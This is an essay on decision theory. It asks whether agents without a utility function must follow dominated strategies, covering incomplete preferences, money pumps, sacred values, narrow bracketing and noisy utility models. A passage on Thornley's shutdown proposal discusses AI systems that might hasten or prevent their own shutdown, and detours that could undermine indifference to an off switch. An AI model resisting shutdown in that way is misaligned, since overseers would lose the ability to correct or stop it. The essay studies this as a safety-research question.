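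| Refuses the first offer | Larger clinic | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accepts the first, refuses the second | Reading scheme | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Accepts both | Smaller clinic | 1/4 | 0 |

When the program takes the reading scheme, it turns down the larger clinic. The rule then forbids switching to the smaller clinic, because it is worse than the larger one, so the program keeps the reading scheme. The program can still end up with health or with reading, but it can't lose 100 patients without gaining anything in return.

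Thornley shows that a rule like this never makes the agent take an option it likes less, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices and take them into account. Suppose the rule forbade the smaller clinic and left only the reading scheme, but the program preferred the smaller clinic. It also prefers the larger clinic to the smaller one, so by transitivity it would prefer the larger clinic to the reading scheme. It would then have foreseen that everything it could get by accepting the first offer was worse than what it already had, and would have refused the offer.

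The rule works only if the program remembers what it has turned down. If the charity offered the reading scheme and the smaller clinic without having offered anything earlier, the program could take either. It refuses the smaller clinic only because it has a record of giving up the larger one. Separate copies of the program can't apply the rule if they handle separate offers and can't see what the others turned down. The charity might then end up with the smaller clinic, although every copy ranks it below the larger one. An agent can safely leave two domains uncompared only if it remembers, when choosing in one, what it gave up in the other.

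### Petersen's proof

Thornley's argument is informal. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) gives proofs and sets a higher standard, requiring an agent to avoid sure losses and also never pass up a sure gain. Suppose the program starts with the smaller clinic and can swap it for the reading scheme, then swap the reading scheme for the larger clinic. If it refuses the first swap, it loses nothing it had, but it misses a sure gain.

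His agent compares whole plans. It discards every plan that it ranks below another available plan, and then every plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has discarded. It also avoids any remaining plan that it previously ranked below another remaining plan. It may follow any of the others.

The proofs apply only to agents whose preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. This condition is weaker than transitivity, but the fruit trader doesn't meet it. Without uncertainty, nobody can force an agent that meets the condition into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead. The agent has to plan ahead to avoid unforced losses and missed gains as well.

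Under uncertainty, the conditions for avoiding loss depend on how the agent plans. The agent can choose a plan that is acceptable from its current position. This works if its preferences stay the same over time and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent instead reasons backwards from the end of the problem, using Petersen's rule at each step, it doesn't need the restriction on probabilities. The proofs don't limit how many choices or options the agent faces.

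An agent that follows the rule can still do badly if it is wrong about what will happen. For example, it might turn down the reading scheme without knowing that a better clinic would have come next. Petersen replies that an agent with complete preferences makes the same mistake when it has the same false beliefs. The mistake comes from those beliefs, so completing the first agent's preferences wouldn't correct it.

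These results show that premise 2 isn't true in general. An agent without a utility function can avoid every dominated strategy if it remembers its past choices and plans ahead. The results don't apply to the health ministry, because its departments use conflicting prices instead of leaving options uncompared.

### One agent as a committee

Gaps in an agent's preferences look less strange if we think of the agent as a group. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change.

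The grant-making program needs only two members. One ranks every health scheme above every reading scheme, and the other does the reverse. They agree on rankings within each field, so both will vote to replace the smaller clinic with the larger one. The first member vetoes replacing a clinic with a reading scheme, and the second vetoes the opposite change.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles if the number of options is finite. Some preferences need more than two members, and mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the order dimension. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) proves a related result for agents that face uncertainty. When he removes completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent instead of just one.

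Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Markets are very hard to exploit, but economists have found that in general no single utility function describes a market. What a market does depends on how wealth is divided among its traders, who will never agree to hand their wealth to each other. So two markets with the same prices can behave differently if they reached those prices by different routes. Wentworth also guesses that a committee is a better model of human behaviour than a single utility function.

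When Thornley's agent has no preference between two options, it may pick either, but Wentworth's committee vetoes the swap and keeps what it has. The committee therefore won't trade the larger clinic for the reading scheme and then the reading scheme for the smaller clinic. But if it starts with the smaller clinic, it will veto the reading scheme and never reach the larger clinic.

### Why the committee might fill its gaps

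Wentworth later changed his mind. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares convinced him that the members of such a committee would do better by making a deal, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument. They imagine choosing a pizza together. Three of the toppings matter here, with these utilities:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
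| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Wentworth vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The grants have the same structure, with the smaller clinic in place of mushroom, the larger clinic in place of pepperoni and the reading scheme in place of anchovy.

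Suppose, with invented figures, that on 100 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 50 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If they veto every offer, Wentworth's total utility is 100 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 250, and Lorell's is 100 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 250.

Before the first evening, they could sign a contract in which Lorell gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni, and they toss a coin once to decide whether Wentworth gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy. On average, they would then have 50 evenings of each topping. The expected number of anchovy evenings doesn't change, but 50 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, so each man's expected total rises to 300.

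The coin balances the two concessions. If Wentworth always gave up his veto, anchovy would become more common, and the contract would favour Lorell. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them, it can fill its gaps at random, with probabilities that make B more likely and A less likely and leave C as likely as before. If it has no such trio of options, a utility function already describes it. They conclude that systems with incomplete preferences tend to fill the gaps until a utility function describes them.

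The argument depends on several conditions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The members must agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. Their bargaining must not break down. The offers must have some chance of being made. Oddly, the members must also look far ahead when they sign the contract but ignore what comes next when they vote on a swap. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this inconsistency would make sense if a designer, or a training process, fixed the preferences in advance.

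### Does a far-sighted agent need the contract?

Thornley replies, in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, that the contract fixes a problem the veto created. He proposes a fuller version of his rule, which he calls Caprice, that also stops an agent from missing sure gains. If a far-sighted agent with mushroom knows that anchovy leads to pepperoni, the rule requires it to make at least the first swap. It ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, so no evening is wasted on mushroom and a contract has nothing to improve.

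A short-sighted agent might stay with mushroom without knowing that it could have got pepperoni. Thornley compares it to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent never notices the loss, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

A far-sighted designer could still notice the loss and fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts this, but he points out that coherence arguments were supposed to show that advanced agents would correct themselves. Even a designer doesn't always gain. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would later give it the chance to take A+, an improved version of A. The other half, choosing A would later lead to B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance that it misses an improvement is

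0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so giving the agent a fixed preference for A or B changes nothing. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, a preference for B reduces the chance to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead.

Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will get. He suspects that Thornley's examples work because they are small, which in effect gives most possible trades a probability of zero. Thornley extended the rule to cover uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance that someone will offer pepperoni later, and the agent would then accept with probability p, taking anchovy now is a gamble with a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and a 1 − 0.5p chance of anchovy. The agent compares this gamble with mushroom and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated.

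This answer works, but it assumes that an agent with gaps can compare gambles sensibly, and philosophers disagree about how. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains approval for a clinic and which contains approval for a reading scheme. The charity adds a dollar to the left envelope, which is too little to settle any choice between health and reading. However the coin lands, the program has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes, so a principle called Statewise Maximality lets it take either. But each envelope has a 50% chance of containing the clinic and a 50% chance of containing the reading scheme, and the left one has an extra dollar in both cases, so another principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires the program to prefer the left envelope. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue for the second principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.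 If they are right, an agent can leave two domains uncompared but still has to rank some gambles that involve both.

### Do the gaps last?

An agent that follows Thornley's rule might avoid dominated strategies only by gradually filling the gaps in its preferences. This matters because, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they stay useful and let people switch them off. Roughly, such a system would have no preference between outcomes that differ in when it shuts down, so it would have no reason to hasten or prevent its shutdown. The outcomes for each shutdown time are like a domain, and the proposal depends on keeping those domains uncompared.

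Petersen argues that an agent following his rule can still have gaps in its preferences. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone for the water. Wentworth objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete.

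Petersen replied that if we treat those preferences as complete, we will mispredict later choices. Suppose the program is offered the larger clinic, the smaller clinic and the reading scheme, and takes the reading scheme. If we explain this by saying that it is indifferent between the reading scheme and the larger clinic, we have to predict that it will always choose a slightly better reading scheme over the larger clinic. If it instead has a gap between health and reading, it might still choose the larger clinic.

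He also proves a limit on how far gaps can close when the agent comes across choices it hadn't anticipated. Gaps can close only if new options appear, in which case having turned something down may rule out some later choices. But suppose the options fall into groups, with everything comparable inside a group and nothing comparable between groups. The agent can then always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. The grant-making program has two groups, so it can still choose either the best health scheme or the best reading scheme.

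This proof leaves out chance events and requires a very clean separation between domains. An agent that can't rank a clinic against a reading scheme might still prefer a cure for malaria to a single shelf of books. Its options then don't fall into separate groups, so the limit no longer applies. Most real gaps in ranking are probably like this, since a large enough improvement to one option usually makes it preferable.

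Even a lasting gap doesn't stop an agent from moving between two domains. Another commenter on Petersen's essay pointed out that a far-sighted agent will cross from one domain to the other if that leads to something better in the domain where it started. The program would give up the smaller clinic for a reading scheme to get the larger clinic. Similar detours could be dangerous in a system that Thornley hoped would ignore its off switch. Petersen replied that the full shutdown proposal places further requirements on the agent, but he hadn't yet worked out how his rule would combine with them.

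The rule protects an agent with gaps from losses, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the gaps. Thornley himself points out this further weakness and calls it "a serious limitation" of his proposal. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist any change that would make it prefer Y, because it would then choose something it now considers worse. An agent with no preference between them lacks that reason. If somebody gave the program a preference for clinics over reading schemes, for example, it would choose clinics, which it doesn't now consider worse.

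### The demand for an example

Some readers of *There are no coherence theorems* thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Thornley answered that this leaves both kinds unspecified. Some ways of specifying them produce real theorems, but those theorems don't show that an agent without a utility function will follow dominated strategies. Other ways produce statements that would show this, but nobody has proved them. His answer is convincing, because premise 2 depends on the claim about dominated strategies, and changing the definition doesn't prove that claim.

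Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case: a powerful agent that steers the future, doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser, and isn't dominated. He complained that Thornley's argument was like pointing to a rock, which never loses a trade because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He offered an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" that prefers A to a slightly worse A− and has a gap between B and each of them.

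The grant-making program is a toy example, but it shows that an agent can be incoherent and undominated. It always chooses the larger clinic over the smaller one, sometimes chooses a reading scheme over either, and refuses the smaller clinic after giving up the larger. Another commenter suggested that Thornley should have cited markets, which are powerful as well. Wentworth and Lorell treat markets as a challenge to economists, arguing that if no utility function describes a market, somebody could earn money by arranging the contracts that would give it one. They expect most of the work to be designing those contracts and persuading people to sign them, and that work might be why gaps in markets' preferences remain.

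Thornley accepts that the most powerful agent people could build might be very close to an expected utility maximiser. But he objects to the claim that an agent that starts out differently will become one to avoid dominated strategies.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) accepts that an agent can protect itself by taking account of its past choices, and discusses which kinds of agents people will want to train and use. One example is a chess program that considers only legal moves. It plays far better than any human and never tries to win by hacking its opponent's computer. The author expects many companies to prefer systems with similarly limited concerns, such as a coding agent that cares only about the quality of its code, but is unsure whether people can build very powerful systems this way.

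## Does incoherence in one domain spread to the others?

An agent with gaps in its preferences can keep two domains separate because it has no view on how they compare. Most agents that handle money do compare domains, since they put prices on things in every one. A contradiction about one price might then disrupt all the others. Katja Grace, who replied to Shah that agents face pressure to be coherent, has argued that even a tiny contradiction can have this effect.

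### Crossing curves

Grace's example is an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2.

An indifference curve connects combinations of goods that an agent considers equally good. On a graph with apples along the bottom and dollars up the side, an agent that values an apple at $1 has curves that are parallel straight lines. It will move along a line by swapping apples for dollars one for one, and it will move up to a higher line but never down to a lower one. If it also values an apple at $2, it has a second, steeper set of lines that cross the first. It can then get from any combination to any other by following a line from one set and then a line from the other, accepting every swap along the way.

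To change its stock of apples by a and its money by d, the agent buys

2a + d apples at $1 each, and −a − d apples at $2 each,

where a negative number means selling. Suppose it has four apples and we want to leave it with two apples and no money. Then a is −2 and d is 0, so it sells four apples at $1 and buys two at $2. It doesn't object to any of these trades, so four apples are implicitly worth the same to it as two.

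The incoherence spreads to anything else the agent values in dollars. Suppose it values an apple at both $1 and $2, and a loaf of bread at $2. At $1 per apple, the loaf is worth two apples, and at $2 per apple, two apples are worth $4. The loaf is therefore worth $4 as well, and by the same steps $8, $16 and so on. In the other direction, the loaf is worth one apple at $2, and an apple is also worth $1, so the loaf is worth $1 too. Grace concludes that such an agent is effectively indifferent between everything, even if all its other preferences make sense. It wouldn't even have a reason to correct its apple prices, because it could value coherent and contradictory prices equally.

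She compares this with logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. But she says that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything. She suggests there might be a "restricted region of incoherence" in some cases, though she says she hasn't thought this through.

### Who makes the chain of comparisons?

If a preference is a disposition to choose, we can test Grace's conclusion by offering the agent either four apples or two. It will probably take four, and its contradictory prices don't imply that it would be indifferent. The two quantities are linked only by a chain of swaps, so the argument works only if an agent that is indifferent to each swap is also indifferent between the first and last quantities. This is true of coherent agents, but an agent with two prices for an apple is already incoherent, so we can't assume it is true here.

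The conclusion therefore describes what the agent does only if something combines the links of the chain. The agent might do this itself. For example, a purchasing program might price a loaf of bread by converting it into apples and then converting the apples into dollars. Its contradiction about apples will then distort its price for bread. A program that keeps a separate dollar price for bread and never consults its apple prices can have the same contradiction and still buy bread sensibly.

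Logicians have built systems, called paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. The usual proof that it does has two steps. Suppose it is raining and it is not raining. Since it is raining, either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon must be made of cheese. Some paraconsistent logics reject the second step, because if "it is raining" can be both true and false, its falsity no longer shows that the moon is made of cheese. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski took another approach in the 1940s. He treated statements as contributions to a discussion, in which one speaker may assert something that another denies, and his logic doesn't automatically combine the two assertions into a single premise.

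Early calculus worked a little like this. To find the slope of x², mathematicians considered a tiny increase h and divided the change in x² by it:

(2xh + h²)/h = 2x + h.

They then dropped the h and got the right answer, 2x. Dividing by h requires that it isn't zero, and dropping it treats it as zero. Critics complained about the contradiction, but mathematicians kept getting correct results for more than a century before others put calculus on a firmer basis. The earlier mathematicians used each assumption at its own stage of the calculation and didn't deduce from the contradiction that 1 equals 2.

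### An agent with a hundred dollars

An agent that never chains its comparisons can still lose all its money to someone who chains them. Suppose it has one apple and $100, will sell an apple for $1, and will buy one for $2. If a trader buys the apple and sells it back, the agent has its apple and $99. After a hundred rounds, it has the apple and no money.

If a contradiction in one domain
 causes an agent to lose its money, the agent can no longer buy bread, even if its preferences about bread are coherent. A contradiction can therefore affect another domain through the agent's reasoning or through its finances. Storing the price of bread separately protects the agent's reasoning about bread but not its money.

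A budget can limit the damage done through the second route. The table shows how much the same trader can take from the agent under different arrangements if the agent never notices what is happening.

| Arrangement | Rounds before trading stops | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| All $100 available for fruit | 100 | $100 |
| Separate fruit account holding $10 | 10 | $10 |
| At most $10 spent on buying fruit, however much comes in from sales | 5 | $5 |
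| Fruit account holding $10, refilled each week from the other $90 | 100, over ten weeks | $100 |

With a separate account of $10, the agent keeps $90 for bread and everything else. The fourth arrangement only slows the loss, because money still moves from the other domains to the one with the contradiction.

A small contradiction can also do little harm even without a budget, if the agent makes few trades. AI Impacts compares two imaginary creatures, one that consistently values red balls twelve times as much as blue ones and one that values them inconsistently. It describes them as very similar, except that the consistent one is a little less wasteful. Most slightly incoherent agents are more like the inconsistent creature than like an agent that is indifferent between everything, provided that nobody is leading them through a circle of trades.

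### Refusing to exchange

In the extreme case, the agent has no money budgeted for apples and pays for them with vouchers that nobody will exchange for cash. A trader can then take all its vouchers but none of its money.

People often set up barriers like this without thinking of money pumps. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. They call an exchange of money for something sacred a taboo trade-off. In their first experiment, they asked politically active students to judge ordinary deals, such as buying a house, and taboo ones, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt a child. The taboo deals averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale of moral outrage, and the ordinary ones averaged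 2.68. Neither kind bothered libertarians much, while Marxists also objected to many of the ordinary deals, so the barrier's position depends a good deal on the community.

Yudkowsky's hospital example comes from the second experiment, which had 228 participants. Some read about Robert's choice between the boy's transplant and the $1 million. The rest read about what the researchers call a tragic trade-off, in which Robert had one liver for two dying boys. In each group, some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought about it for a long time.

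| Robert's choice | Average outrage if he decided quickly | Average outrage if he deliberated |
|---|---|---|
| A child or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child or another | 4.37 | 3.18 |

On average, participants thought better of Robert for agonising over a choice between two children, but worse of him for agonising over a choice between a child and a sum of money. These averages combine cases where he saved the boy with cases where he didn't, so the extra outrage is a response to his making the comparison at all.

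Refusing to compare also saves effort. *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, in The MIT Press Reader, observes that people who don't drink never have to ask themselves whether they have had enough. The refusal can also keep a contradiction in one domain from affecting others. For example, a believer whose preferences among three pilgrimages form a cycle won't lose their rent money as a result if they never pay to exchange one pilgrimage for another.

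One reader of Grace's essay suggested that sacred and ordinary values might work this way, so that one set could be incoherent and the other coherent. The same reader thought it might be enough for exchange to run in only one direction, but that protects only the domain whose goods can't be traded for the other's. Suppose someone will spend money on sacred things but never accept money for them. If their preferences about fruit are contradictory, a trader can take their cash but not their sacred things. If their preferences about sacred things are contradictory, a trader can charge for each swap until their money is gone.

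Such barriers may be weaker in practice than ratings of outrage suggest. The ratings measure what people say about a trade, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people's actual choices may not match their high-sounding declarations. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A hospital might do this by comparing the boy with the patients whom the $1 million could save, instead of with the money, and a trader could use a similar redescription to get past the barrier.

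### Noticing the loop

People can also protect themselves by noticing that they have come back to where they started. Another reader replied to Grace with an example about a prize. The winner can have one of three sets of plates:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five plates that are merely all right

Many people might choose B over A because it has more plates and they can keep the ugly ones as spares. They might also choose C over B, and A over C, for the better average quality. These choices form a cycle. The reader based the example on similar findings in Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and admitted that nobody seemed to have run this exact experiment.

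Someone else objected that B beats C outright, since it contains five lovely plates and the winner could throw the rest away. The reply was that people might not notice this if all fifteen plates in B had the same design and ten were cracked, because they would see one damaged set. Nobody can think about every aspect of a situation at once, and each pair of options draws attention to a different aspect.

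Suppose someone has A and pays 25 cents to switch to B, another 25 cents to switch to C, and another 25 cents to get back to A. The reader expected them to notice the problem quickly, because they would also compare their position with their starting position. That comparison is much easier than the others because only the money differs: they have the same plates and 75 cents less.

This also answers Grace's puzzle about why an incoherent agent would want to reform. Between A with 75 cents and A without it, the winner knows which is better, whatever they think about B and C. They can act on that preference by refusing another round of trades, without repairing the cycle in their preferences. They might well choose B over A the next day if nobody reminds them.

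But the agent has to remember where it began. A circuit of trades that takes a year, or passes through several departments with separate records, is harder to spot than three swaps in an afternoon. The agent also has to care about what it has at the end. If it enjoys the swapping enough to pay 75 cents for it, the trades aren't a loss.

Planning ahead stops a simple money pump even earlier. Suppose the fruit trader starts with an apple and knows it will be offered a quince, then a pear, then an apple, at ten cents per trade, and that the offers will end if it refuses one. It can see that if it accepted the pear, it would then trade the pear for an apple and end up with an apple again, thirty cents poorer. It would rather keep the quince. So it trades its apple for the quince, which it prefers, and refuses the pear.

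The philosopher Ned McClennen concluded that money pumps work only on short-sighted agents. Rabinowicz, who had argued along the same lines, discovered in 1997 that a modified pump can also exploit agents that plan ahead by reasoning backwards from the last choice. This kind of planning relies on the awkward assumption that an agent would keep trusting its own future rationality even after acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this difficulty with a type of problem in which, at every point, an agent reasoning backwards would make a move that ends the dealing. The agent's loss is therefore complete after its first move, so there is no repeating cycle of trades for it to notice.

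### Somebody has to offer the trades

An agent may fail to notice its contradictions and still lose nothing if nobody offers it the trades that exploit them, as Bales argued about the rare mineral. But apples are traded often, and an ordinary grocer who buys them at $1 and sells them at $2 could take the agent's whole $100 without knowing anything about its preferences. Contradictions are therefore more likely to lose the agent money when they concern things people trade often.

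The trades also have to suit the agent's preferences in less obvious ways. *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that a money pump assumes the agent still prefers a slightly worse version of some option to another option, and that earlier trades don't affect whether it wants later ones. An agent that loses interest in apples after buying the same one back twice doesn't meet the second condition, so the grocer gets only $2 from it.

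### Two gambles on one sheet of paper

Keeping domains apart can stop a contradiction in one from spreading to the others, but it can also cause losses when none of them contains a contradiction. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 students two decisions together and told them to look at both before choosing.

| Decision | Option | Share who chose it |
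|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

The most popular combination was A with D, which 73% of the students chose. Only 3% chose B with C. But adding up the amounts shows that B with C is better:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
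|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

B with C offers the same chances as A with D and leaves people $10 better off in either case, so A with D is dominated. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose B with C.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that each additional dollar matters less as a gain or loss grows, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to take risks to avoid losses. A gain of $240 feels like more than 24% of a gain of $1,000, so the sure gain is attractive. A loss of $750 feels more than 75% as bad as a loss of $1,000, so people gamble to avoid it.

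If we treat gains and losses as two domains, the choice in each is coherent. Choosing A fits a utility function on which each further dollar gained matters less, and choosing D fits one on which each further dollar lost matters less. But if the outcome is the final total of money, no utility function that favours more money fits both choices, so the incoherence is between domains. This differs from the health ministry's conflict over the price of a life, because someone who chooses A and D may be applying one consistent set of values to the $240 and the $750 separately rather than to their sum.

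Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means deciding each choice on its own, without regard to its combined effect with other choices.

### When separate decisions go wrong

Tversky and Kahneman's example depends on people switching from caution to risk-taking. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that such a switch isn't necessary. Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is the amount of expected money an agent would give up to avoid a gamble:

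risk premium = expected value of the gamble − sure amount the agent considers equally good.

Suppose an agent brackets narrowly, meaning that it makes each choice without considering the others, and that adding a fixed sum to all of a gamble's payoffs changes the agent's risk premium by more than some amount δ. Then there is a pair of independent choices, each with two options, in which the agent picks a combination that is worse by δ than another available combination. The proof assumes that the agent can compare all gambles, prefers more money to less, and values each gamble the same as some sure amount, but it doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

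An example with invented figures shows how the proof works. Ann considers a coin toss for $0 or $100 to be as good as $40 for certain. The toss is worth $50 on average, so her risk premium is $10. When the toss is for $1,000 or $1,100, she is more relaxed and considers it as good as $1,048, a premium of only $2. Someone offers her two choices:

- $41 for certain, or a toss for $0 or $100
- $1,047 for certain, or a toss for $1,000 or $1,100

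Ann takes the sure $41 in the first offer and the toss in the second, so she ends up with $1,041 or $1,141. The opposite choices would have given her $1,047 or $1,147, with the same chances. She is certain to be $6 worse off than if she had made them, although she was cautious both times and each choice was right by her own standards. The $6 is the $8 difference between her two premiums, less the $2 needed to make her choices definite.

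Nobody can do this to an agent whose risk premium never changes when a fixed sum is added. Among agents that maximise expected utility, these are the ones with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility function for money has the form

u(x) = α − βe^(−rx).

Here r measures the agent's caution, and α and β only set the scale. Adding a sum s to every payoff multiplies the second term by e^(−rs) for every gamble, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. An agent like this makes the same choice in one domain whatever independent risks it is running in another, so its domains can draw on the same money without sharing any information. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that narrow bracketing never leads such an agent to make dominated choices.

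The exception for constant absolute risk aversion covers only independent gambles. If gambles in different domains can depend on the same events, a narrow bracketer is safe only if it is risk-neutral. Economists also widely agree that constant absolute risk aversion isn't the best description of people, who seem to become less cautious about a given gamble when they already have more. Rabin and Weizsäcker add that the evidence for this usually assumes that people ignore their income from elsewhere.

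Looking at the total some of the time doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose an agent maximises

κ × (expected utility of the total) + (1 − κ) × (sum of the expected utilities of the separate results),

where κ is the weight it gives to the whole. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that if the utility function doesn't have the constant form, some pair of choices will lead the agent to a dominated combination for any κ below 1. The theorem says nothing about how often an agent will meet such a pair, and the loss may be small.

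### How often people do it

To see how common the mistake is, Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the 1981 experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. In the version with real money, the sure gain was £2.40 and the sure loss £7.50, so choosing A and D cost a participant 10p. They also surveyed a representative sample of Americans about hypothetical gambles, including some new ones.

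| Setting | Dominated choices when people decided separately | Dominated choices when people saw the combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes | 34% | Not tested |
| Laboratory, large hypothetical stakes | 54% | Not tested |
| Survey, the 1981 gambles | 66% | 6% |
| Survey, gambles around $850 and −$650 | 40% | 3% |
| Survey, gambles around $0 and −$500 | 50% | 29% |

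In most rows where people saw the combinations, the mistake nearly disappeared. People could recognise the better combination but didn't look for it on their own. The last row is an exception. Its first decision was between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and its second was between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and accepting the second is worse by $50 on average, yet 29% chose that combination even after seeing the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation, and narrow bracketing can't be the cause.

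People in the survey made an estimated 89% or so of their decisions with narrow brackets. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is surely false, but the evidence that people bracket narrowly doesn't depend on this assumption. When two groups faced the same gambles bracketed in different ways, at most 33% of choices could have come from people who considered the total and preferred more money to less, even if their attitudes to risk varied. The evidence on large stakes is weaker, because all the large sums were hypothetical. With small sums, whether participants were actually paid made no significant difference.

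Respondents who solved all three of the survey's mathematical problems made dominated choices only slightly less often than the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The arithmetic in these gambles is easy, so people probably made dominated choices because they weren't in the habit of adding the two results together.

Rabin and Weizsäcker didn't investigate whether pairs of choices that lead people to dominated combinations are common outside experiments, or whether businesses can profit by arranging them. They do point out that someone who faces enough varied decisions will end up with a dominated combination if even one pair has the wrong structure. Most decisions in life are also further apart in time than two questions on one sheet of paper.

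Narrow bracketing keeps choices coherent within each domain and loses money overall. Considering the domains together fixes this, but it also lets a contradiction in one domain spread to the others. The agent with the $10 fruit budget faces this tradeoff. Suppose it could buy a crate of apples for $30 and resell it to a neighbour for $60. The budget stops it from making that $30 profit, but also stops any grocer from taking its other $90. Whether the budget helps depends on whether the agent is more likely to meet the neighbour or the grocer, and on how soon it would notice that it was buying the same apple again.

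## How do utility models treat an agent that is inconsistent in places?

No single utility function fits an agent that will sell an apple for $1 and buy it back for $2. Economists and psychologists still fit utility functions to people who contradict themselves, because nearly everyone does. They can treat the contradictions as random errors, measure their cost, explain them with more than one preference ranking, or set the contradictory comparisons aside.

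All four approaches can be tested on the program that makes purchases for a large employer. In its three medical choices, the program picks the scanner over an extra nurse, the nurse over vaccines, and vaccines over the scanner, which forms a cycle. Its three office choices are consistent, with the laptop first, the printer second and the desk last.

### Contradictions as noise

In the 1920s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that people contradict themselves because their impression of each option varies from moment to moment. In his model, each option has a fixed value u plus a random error, and people choose whichever option has the higher total at the time. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

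P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ converts the difference in value into a probability. Equal values give 50%, and a large difference gives almost 100%.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, with a formula that is easier to work with:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(B) − u(A))).

In this model the odds of choosing A over B are e^(u(A) − u(B)), so the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If the overseers make each offer 20 times, the program might take the laptop over the printer 16 times, or odds of 4 to 1, and the printer over the desk 15 times, or 3 to 1. The model predicts odds of 12 to 1 for the laptop over the desk, or about 18 times in 20. If the program does roughly that, one set of values explains all its office choices, including the occasional lapses.

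Suppose the program follows each step of its medical cycle 16 times out of 20. The odds at each step are 4 to 1, so their product around the cycle is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In the model, this product must be exactly 1, because every value is added once and subtracted once on the way round. The best fit therefore gives the scanner, the nurse and the vaccines the same value and predicts 10 out of 20 for each pair. The program actually follows its cycle fairly reliably. A fair coin lands heads 16 or more times in 20 tosses less than 1% of the time, and here the same thing happens for all three pairs. Anyone who read only the fitted values would miss this pattern and conclude that the program was indifferent.

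Whether anyone notices depends on how they report the fit. Suppose an evaluator tests 120 comparisons. The model predicts 98% of the 100 office comparisons correctly and 55% of the 20 medical ones. Overall it predicts

(100 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.55) / 120 = 109 / 120,

or about 91%. A program that made scattered mistakes in 9% of its choices, in every domain, would get the same score. The medical comparisons fit 43 percentage points worse than the others, but they are only a sixth of the total, so they lower the average by about 7 points. With 1,000 office comparisons instead of 100, the average would be 97%.

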